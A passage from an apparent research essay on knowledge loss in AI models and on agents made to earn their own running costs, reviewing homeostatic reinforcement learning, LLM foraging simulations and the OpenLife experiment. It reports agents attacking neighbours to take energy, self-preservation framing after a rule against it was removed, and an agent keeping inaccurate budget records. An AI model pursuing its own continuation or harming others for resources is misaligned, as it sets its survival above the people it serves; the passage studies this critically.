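Losing 26 of 100 facts in 300 steps corresponds to a u of about 0.1% per step. At that rate, only about five facts would remain intact after 3,000 steps. For a large language model whose operator copies its weights exactly, u is practically zero, so its knowledge would be the same after any number of copies, including facts nobody ever asks for, such as the capital of France.

Hintze also used the weights themselves as the genome, with a program that copied and slightly altered them. In 12 of the populations with the highest mutation rate, the program evolved to stop making alterations, so the copies became exact. This kept those populations from losing anything more, but also from adapting. Bacteria can't do this because no organism copies its DNA perfectly.

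The other causes of reductive evolution are also absent in AI systems. Stored weights have no bias towards deletion, and they aren't passed down through a small population. If a company's current model gets worse, engineers can load an older checkpoint, whereas *Buchnera* can't go back to an earlier version of its genome.

Trained models can still lose abilities when people change them. Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little to performance on the developers' tests, so it may remove knowledge those tests don't cover. Further training can overwrite what a model learned before. A model such as Composer, which Cursor retrains every few hours on its users' coding work, therefore resembles Hintze's lineages more than a file on a disk does. Its knowledge of poetry could drift unless something in the training or the tests protects it.

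Replacement carries a similar risk if the new model learns from the old one's output. Hintze tested this by training a new network on text generated by Qwen3-0.6B, a small published language model. After about two billion tokens, the new network beat guessing on standard tests by about a third as much as the original did. It retained a larger share of the facts that the original predicted most confidently than of other facts. Developers can avoid much of this loss by also training the new model on human text, so that it can learn facts directly from that text.

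Developers might also have a reason to let a model lose knowledge that something else supplies. If a search tool can look up the height of every mountain, a smaller model that uses the tool may be cheaper than a larger one that stores those heights. This resembles the Black Queen hypothesis, except that a person makes the choice and the model doesn't compete with its neighbours for food. The smaller model would still need to recognise when to search and tell good results from bad ones, just as *Bdellovibrio* still has to find its prey.

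## What happens when AI agents must pay for their own running

Domestication and life inside a host usually change an organism's surroundings as well as its upkeep, so the effect of upkeep is hard to isolate. With AI agents, researchers could change only who pays. If self-maintenance leads a system to model its world, an agent that earns its own running costs should learn more about whatever affects those costs than an identical agent whose costs someone else pays. Researchers have built several kinds of agent that must earn or forage to keep running, but none of the attempts described here includes that comparison.

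### Learning driven by internal balance

The idea of giving a machine something to keep in balance goes back to Ashby. As Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023) recount in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, he defined survival as keeping certain "essential variables", such as body temperature, within limits. Keramati and Gutkin, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built on this the reward described earlier, which an agent earns by moving closer to its best internal state. If d_t is the distance from that state at time t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, the total reward is

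Σ γ^t (d_t − d_{t+1}) = d_0 − (1 − γ) Σ γ^t d_{t+1}

The agent can't change its starting distance d_0, so it earns the most reward by keeping all the later distances small. Staying in balance is therefore the same problem as maximising this reward. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated animal that heard a bell before each spell of cold and learned to shiver at the bell, before its temperature fell.

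More complex behaviour can develop in the same way. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal to keep two nutrients near their target levels. It had to control eight joints and find two kinds of food, and it "died" if either nutrient strayed too far from its target. Its long-term foraging patterns resembled those measured in real animals. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that agents with similar motivation learned to collect water, fight and build shelters in the game Crafter.

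Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, proposed that such agents would also develop world models that nobody had designed, provided their networks had a memory. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, tested part of this idea in a very simple world. Food was behind one of three levers, and at each step it had a 1% chance of moving. The agent lost 0.05 units of energy per step and gained 0.12 whenever it ate. To keep its energy steady, it had to eat on about 42% of steps, but choosing levers at random would feed it on only 30%.

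Agents that received their last action as an input survived longer than agents that didn't. In one example, an agent with this input followed the food from lever to lever, while an agent without it survived only while the food stayed at the same lever. Both kinds could starve, so the threat of death wasn't enough to make an agent track the food; it also needed its last action as an input. Agents that received the reward itself as an input did better still, and earlier researchers had found similar abilities in networks trained on ordinary rewards. Yoshida didn't report a control agent that earned the same reward for finding food but couldn't die.

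Death in these simulations also doesn't meet the self-maintenance premise, because it only ends an episode, and the same network then starts another. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) comes a little closer by giving agents a vulnerable body, so an agent is less able to look after itself when it falls out of balance.

### Language models short of food

Language models can forage without any of this training. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents based on eight models on a 30×30 grid. An agent used 1 unit of energy per step when it stayed still and 2 when it moved, while a food source supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Depending on the experiment, agents could also share energy, kill others to take theirs, or use 150 units to reproduce. The instructions explained these rules but didn't tell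 the agents to survive.

An agent based on GPT-4.1 gathered nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps when the positions of nearby objects were listed as coordinates. When the same surroundings were shown as a map made of text characters, all the models gathered only a third to a half as much, although the energy requirements were the same. Nothing in the simulation changed the models' weights, so their foraging skills must have come from training.

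In a harsher test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

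Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it mostly disappeared when the wording presented survival as only a game. The result seems to be better evidence that wording matters, because the agents were equally short of energy in both versions. The evidence is also weak, because the published figures fit only six trials per condition. GPT-4o probably went from five attacks in six trials to one, and a gap that large would occur about 8% of the time even if the wording made no difference.

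The researchers also told agents to fetch treasure from the north. GPT-4o always followed this instruction when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it had to cross poison it had been told was deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always followed it in both cases. Turning back doesn't clearly show that an agent put survival before its task, because an agent that dies on the way can't collect the treasure either.

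### Six agents with $600 each

In OpenLife, Masumori and colleagues gave six language-model agents a real starting budget of $600 each. Every call an agent made to its language model used up some of the money, and running out counted as death. None earned enough to keep running. From 9 May 2026, the researchers gave each agent $15 a day, so whether it kept running no longer depended on what it earned.

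In mid-June an agent called sami sold a collection of its essays to a stranger for $5. Masumori and colleagues describe this as the first income that an OpenLife agent earned outside any task they had assigned. By 13 August sami had counted eleven sales, according to samiopenlife's post *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells* on the agent's blog. At $5 each, eleven sales would pay for less than four days of sami's running costs.

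The agents built up records of their surroundings. Each agent's memory was a network of short statements, with links for relations such as cause, time and motive. A language model linked statements based on their meaning and set the strength of each link. For example, a link might connect sending an article to a website with the website's later rejection of it. A prediction tool could follow the causal links forward from an action to suggest its results. After about ten weeks, the main part of sami's network had 2,690 items and 10,210 links, including a cluster about failed ways of making money.

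Some of these records concerned threats. An agent called liv accepted a software access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents later began to record how much they trusted each contact. When one of them exposed a fraudulent job site, the others received a warning.

The causal links have the form of a world model, but Masumori and colleagues tested only how well the memory answered 12 questions about its contents, not whether its causal predictions came true. They also built the system to record causes, so the agents would probably have recorded them even with unlimited money.

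Sami kept poor records of its own budget. samiopenlife's *What $15 a Day Buys You*, written on day 58, put its running costs at $15 a day, but samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, written on day 79, put them at $30. The $2,370 total had already appeared in sami's *The Paper Got Rejected* (2026), dated day 75, so either the agent had spent nothing in those four days or one of the figures was wrong. Few facts mattered more to the agent's continuation, but having a budget evidently didn't make it record them accurately.

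### Why the agents earned so little

Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. Websites designed for people require phone numbers and tests that exclude software, and several places where sami tried to publish or find work banned it or rejected its bids. They also found that language models good at solving problems people set them were much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep them running. They suggest having one part of the system choose goals and pass concrete tasks to another.

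This difference fits the third position. Developers have trained models extensively on tasks that people set, but much less on deciding which tasks would pay for the electricity. Needing money doesn't give an agent that training.

Other attempts had similar results. The agent that wrote *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026) had about $10 and instructions to cover its costs or eventually shut down. It earned nothing in 12 days. *Can an AI agent pay for itself?* (2026), a one-person project, also reports a negative result, but warns that a single agent can't show whether agents in general can cover their costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) reports that no comprehensive benchmark yet measured an agent's income and running costs together.

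### Budget, imitation or instructions

At least three things could explain why an agent saves money or attacks a neighbour for food. It may have learned to do so from having a budget, it may be imitating how people in its training text behave when they are short of food or money, or somebody may have prompted it to, either directly or by describing it as a living thing.

The agents' instructions probably explain much of what happened in OpenLife. The software it was built on originally included a rule that agents had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed this rule, told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world", and relabelled the speakers in their records from "assistant" and "user" to "self" and "other". The share of activity that agents started themselves then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues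 accept that they can't separate the effect of these changes from behaviour that would have emerged anyway. They also repaired failures, added new components during the run, and didn't hide the purpose of the experiment from the agents.

Sami's own posts also support this. In *Week 1* (2026), sami openlife wrote that it had been "told to live". It also wrote that it began looking for paid programming work after someone called it too complacent.

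Masumori and Ikegami favour imitation as the explanation for their own results, because human writing is full of reasoning about survival. A comparison of different models also suggests that training matters. The company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns under identical rules, each with ten agents that had to earn credits or die. In Huxiu's account, *AI社会实验* (2026), all the Claude agents survived for 15 days without a crime, while all the Grok agents died within four days. The agents in the GPT town kept discussing cooperation and starved. Fortune (2026) identifies their model as GPT-5-mini and reports that they failed to prioritise their own survival. Each town ran only once, but the need to earn was the same in all of them, so it can't explain the differences.

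A little evidence suggests that the size of an agent's budget affects what it does when the instructions stay almost the same. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes two runs with a simulated internet, in which an agent was told that it had either 10,000 or a million tokens left and would "die" without more. The agent with 10,000 tokens often considered what it could still do with them and combined its requests to save tokens, while the agent with a million explored widely. Both concluded that they were in a simulation. One run with each budget can't establish much, and the budget affected these agents only because it was mentioned in their instructions.

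The same problem affects any agent whose weights stay fixed. Reading its balance can change what the agent does, but how it reacts depends on its training and instructions. The agent can learn from the budget itself only if earning or failing to earn changes its weights or notes, or determines which agents keep running.

Agents may also explore when nobody has told them to survive. MIT researchers put copies of Claude Opus 4.7 on a virtual island with no task or goal, as Leong (2026) reports in *Researchers Leave AI Stranded On A Virtual Island With Strange Results*. Wright (2026), in *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*, describes the agents inventing games, building temples and investigating their surroundings. According to LiFO's *Ερευνητές άφησαν AI agents μόνους για 30 ώρες* (2026), exploring freely could improve their performance.

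### A better experiment

A better experiment would give every agent the same model, tools and starting notes, and vary only what happens when an agent can't pay for its own running. The agents would do small paid jobs in a market the researchers set up, and could revise their notes as they worked. After each round, the researchers would copy some of the notes to a new set of agents, so that useful knowledge could accumulate.

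| Group | What happens when an agent's balance reaches zero | Whose notes the next agents receive |
|---|---|---|
| Real budget | It stops permanently | Agents that are still running |
| Free upkeep | Researchers pay and it continues | Agents chosen at random |
| Scored upkeep | Researchers pay and it continues | Agents that would still be running if they had had to pay |

The researchers would then compare what the agents had learned about conditions that affect whether they can keep running. For example, computing might be cheaper at night, one type of customer might never pay, and the server might shut down unless someone renewed its lease every week. For comparison, the market should also contain equally simple facts that don't affect any agent's upkeep, and the agents should come across them just as often. Because agents in the first group may stop early, the researchers should compare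 agents after the same number of steps and include the notes of those that stopped.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that an agent with a body at risk needs a world model that includes the agent itself and predicts whether its present behaviour will keep it intact. This design could test that claim, because agents with a real budget should then be better at forecasting when they will run out of money.

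Two existing benchmarks offer ways to measure this. In *BAGEN* (2026), agents estimate a range for the budget they still need or report that the task is impossible. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents choose different tools when the available budget changes. Researchers could also swap the notes of agents working in markets with different prices and customers, as in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test, and see whether the agents ran out of money sooner.

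The researchers could isolate the effect of instructions by running every group twice, once with a neutral description of the rules and once with a description of the agents as living things. Both descriptions would have to be truthful about whether an agent could really stop. Imitation is harder to remove because every language model has learned from human text. Replacing words such as "energy" and "death" with invented ones might reduce it. Repeating the comparison with small networks like Yoshida's, which learn without human text, would avoid it.

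The experiment would need many more agents than OpenLife had. Suppose 60% of agents with free upkeep learn that computing is cheaper at night, compared with 75% of agents with a real budget. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 150 agents in each group. The agents should work separately so that they don't learn the fact from one another.

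On the third position, the real-budget and scored-upkeep groups should learn the same amount about these conditions, and more than the free-upkeep group, because the same knowledge gets passed on in both. If the agents that could really stop running learned more than the scored ones, that would be evidence that self-maintenance adds something to selection, though with language models the difference might still come from how people write about the prospect of death.
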